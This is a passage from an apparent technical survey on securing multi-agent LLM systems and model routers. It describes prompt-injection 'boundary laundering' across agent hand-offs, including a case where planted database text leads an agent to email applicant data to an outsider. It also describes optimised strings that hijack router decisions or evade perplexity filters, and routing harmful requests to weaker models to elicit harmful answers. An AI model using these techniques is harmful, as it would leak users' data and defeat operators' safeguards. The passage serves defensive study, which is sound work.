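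The idea comes from control-flow integrity, a defence for ordinary programs that Abadi and colleagues set out in 2005. In a buffer overflow, an attacker's data can make a program jump to an instruction it should never reach. Control-flow integrity checks each jump against a map of permitted ones and stops the program if the jump isn't on the map. The map comes largely from the program's code, but a model-driven orchestrator has no such code, so someone has to derive its map from the job.

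For agents, the check can be written as follows. Let E be the set of permitted calls and returns. A run that passes through agents v₀, v₁, …, vₙ complies if, for every step i,

(vᵢ, vᵢ₊₁) ∈ E and the rule for that step holds.

Suppose a user asks to see the contents of a file. The system has an orchestrator, a file reader and a code runner, and the graph for this request is

orchestrator → file reader → orchestrator → user.

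| Step | Normal run | Hijacked run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | orchestrator calls file reader: permitted | orchestrator calls file reader: permitted |
| 2 | file reader reports back: permitted | file reader reports back with the attacker's text: permitted |
| 3 | orchestrator answers the user: permitted | orchestrator calls code runner: blocked |

The block in step 3 doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the text. If the user had asked the system to run the tests described in the file, the graph would need to include a call to the code runner, and it would then permit the hijacked call too. The rule attached to the call would have to distinguish the two calls, for instance by allowing only programs in the project's test folder. A vaguer rule, such as "only run code that serves the user's request", would need a model to interpret it, which would bring back a filter.

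*Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "control-flow integrity" differently. It describes a filter that searches the parts of a single request for forbidden patterns and doesn't check calls between agents.

### Instructions and data between agents

A graph of agents restricts which agents may call which others, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) show in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the message in a permitted call can still redirect the agent that receives it. They study hierarchies in which each agent takes its instructions from one superior and runs CaMeL, which plans before reading any untrusted data. They define control-flow integrity as keeping a run within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information.

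In one example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. An orchestrator gets the data from a database agent and passes a summary to a notification agent, which can send Slack messages and email. Text planted in the database doesn't change the orchestrator's plan or the database agent's plan. But the orchestrator's program inserts the summary into its instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent treats the whole instruction as its user's request, so it writes a plan that also emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

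The task needed every call between agents in this attack, and the extra step was a tool call by the notification agent. A graph that listed only agents would therefore have allowed the attack. If the graph had also listed tools, it could have blocked the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure "boundary laundering" and prove that it is a general problem. They assume that a user can ask an agent to call any of its tools and pass the result to any other, including another agent. Then, in any hierarchy with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some request makes an agent's plan depend on that data. The proof has two cases:

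- If the agent with the tool has a subordinate, it can put the data into the subordinate's instructions.
- If it has a superior, it can return the data, and the superior can quote it in a follow-up request to the same agent.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message in two. In simplified form:

```
# CaMeL in each agent separately
notify("Send this summary to Julie: " + summary)

# Multi-CaMeL
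notify("Send the summary to Julie.", variables={"summary": summary})
```

The notification agent's planner receives only the sentence and the variable's name. Ordinary code in the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the separation doesn't rely on the orchestrator's model to maintain it. This works much like a parameterised database query. The data also keeps its labels after the hand-off.

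To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four agents under an orchestrator. Each figure in the table is a percentage of 949 attacked runs.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
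| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The percentages in the middle column work out to nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, all involving boundary laundering. Securing each agent separately therefore stopped nearly every attack in this benchmark. But AgentDojo's attack texts are fixed and weren't written to cross from one agent to another. An attacker who targeted the hand-offs would probably succeed more often against separate CaMeL agents, so the proof is a better reason to prefer multi-CaMeL than the 0.2-point difference. The low attack success rates for undefended recent models have the same limitation, since the study didn't include the kind of hijacking that worked on the 2024 frameworks.

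Most of the drop in task completion comes from CaMeL itself. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drops were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. Most failures happened because a CaMeL agent can't add a step to its plan, which is also the cause when a single agent runs CaMeL.

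The guarantee has several limits. Untrusted data can still choose between branches already in the plan, which noninterference would forbid. Multi-CaMeL builds on CaMeL's interpreter, so it inherits the fault with skipped branches that Garby and colleagues found, and its check on instructions could miss a dependency. The proof covers only hierarchies, so it doesn't apply to agents that message each other freely or share memory.

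### Permitted calls with bad contents

Suppose the file reader returns a fraudulent bill, and the orchestrator asks a payment agent to pay it. The sequence of calls is what the user wanted, so a graph of permitted calls can't distinguish this payment from an honest one. ControlValve could stop it only if the rule for the payment call covered where the account number came from. Multi-CaMeL would pass the number as a variable without letting it change any agent's plan, but the payment agent would still pay the wrong account. A policy that requires a trusted recipient could block the payment, because multi-CaMeL preserves labels between agents, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without security policies.

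Agents can also pass on bad data by mistake. In several of the maintenance tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the machine or dates in its instructions, so it returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates. The orchestrator had written its program before seeing the reply, and it carried on as if the data were right.

Some recent systems check the history or authority behind an action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a causal graph to record which events led to which others across several agents and tools. Its monitor can allow a call only if the events that led to it include the required approval. This catches violations that a list of permitted calls would miss, such as a payment agent acting on an approval from a different session.

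*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) separates three permissions that multi-agent systems often merge: sending a message to an agent, authorising an action and requesting it. An agent with no authority to approve a payment may still pass on a claim that a manager approved it, so the tool checks a proof of authorisation before it acts. The framework also accounts for an executor whose information is wrong or out of date, which a valid proof can't correct. For example, a manager may have approved a bill that someone else has since paid.

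Signed approvals fail if an attacker controls the agent that signs them. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) tests this case. Four components run in a fixed order, and the last one, the executor, requires a signed token that is valid once, for one task. In one condition, a compromised validator has the signing key and produces a matching token for a forged approval. Because the signature is genuine, the executor also checks the action against a separate policy. One version of that policy is a handwritten list of the resources each action may touch. Most of the paper's results use another version, which copies the correct answers from the test tasks. Those results therefore show what the architecture can do with a perfect policy, which a company wouldn't have.

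### Model routers

Unlike an orchestrator, a model router chooses only which model will answer a query. In the usual design, a small classifier estimates how difficult the query is and sends it to an expensive "strong" model if the score exceeds a threshold, or to a cheaper "weak" model otherwise.

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, call the part of a system that decides how to use its models the control plane. Control-plane integrity means that adversarial queries can't subvert those decisions. The developer's intention is a policy over a series of queries. For example, if a developer wants at most a share ε of q queries to reach the strong model, the policy is

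(1/q) × (number of queries sent to the strong model) ≤ ε.

An attack succeeds if it makes this inequality false, even if every answer is correct. The attacker might want to run up a company's costs or get premium answers at the cheap rate.

Shafran and colleagues found that when they added a short optimised string to every query, four open-source routers sent between 88% and 100% of queries to the strong model. Commercial routers varied widely. One switched 79% to 91% of the queries it had previously sent to a cheap model to the strong model, while another switched only 15% to 21%.

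Filters worked well until the attacker designed strings to evade them. The original strings looked like gibberish, so a filter could flag them for high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. For one router, such a filter caught 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. When Shafran and colleagues optimised a string to look ordinary as well, the same filter caught none, though that result comes from one string and one threshold. Across ten strings on the same maths questions, the filter still did somewhat better than chance, but on two other benchmarks it was close to chance.

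*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter trained specifically for this problem. The filter compares a new query with four normal ones and takes a majority vote on whether it belongs with them. On simple test queries, it reduced the success rate of existing attacks from around 90% or more to zero. An attacker with access to the internals of both the router and the filter still succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, while one who saw only their scores never did. General-purpose filters worked poorly on this task, with PromptGuard flagging nearly every normal query and Llama Guard doing no better than guessing.

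Zhang and colleagues also show that a router's choice of model affects safety as well as cost. An attacker can try to get a harmful request routed to the weaker model, which may be less likely to refuse it. On the most vulnerable of four routers, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer rose from 42.8% to 73.4%.

A limit on each user's access to the strong model wouldn't depend on recognising bad text. Shafran and colleagues discuss such limits but note that some users have legitimate reasons to ask unusually difficult questions, and that an attacker can open many accounts.

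Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriRouter*, address the opposite threat, in which the router itself cheats its clients. A routing company could charge for a premium model but use a cheap one, insert sponsored content into a request, or alter the answer. In VeriRouter, the company first commits to its private routing data and to the text it may add to requests, and an independent auditor approves them. For each request, the client checks three things:

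- a cryptographic proof that the committed rules made the chosen model eligible
- a proof that the router kept the client's messages and added only approved text
- the model provider's signature on the request it received and the answer it returned.

These are zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Generating a selection proof took 21.9 seconds on average, but the whole scheme added only 4.08 seconds per turn, presumably because much of the proving overlaps with the model's response. If the client keeps the same model for a whole conversation, the delay falls to 0.11 seconds per turn.

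The guarantee assumes that model providers are honest and don't collude with the router, and it covers only whether the router followed its rules. If an attacker's string makes an easy query look difficult, the committed rules may make the expensive model eligible, and Yao and colleagues' proof would correctly confirm that the router had followed those rules.
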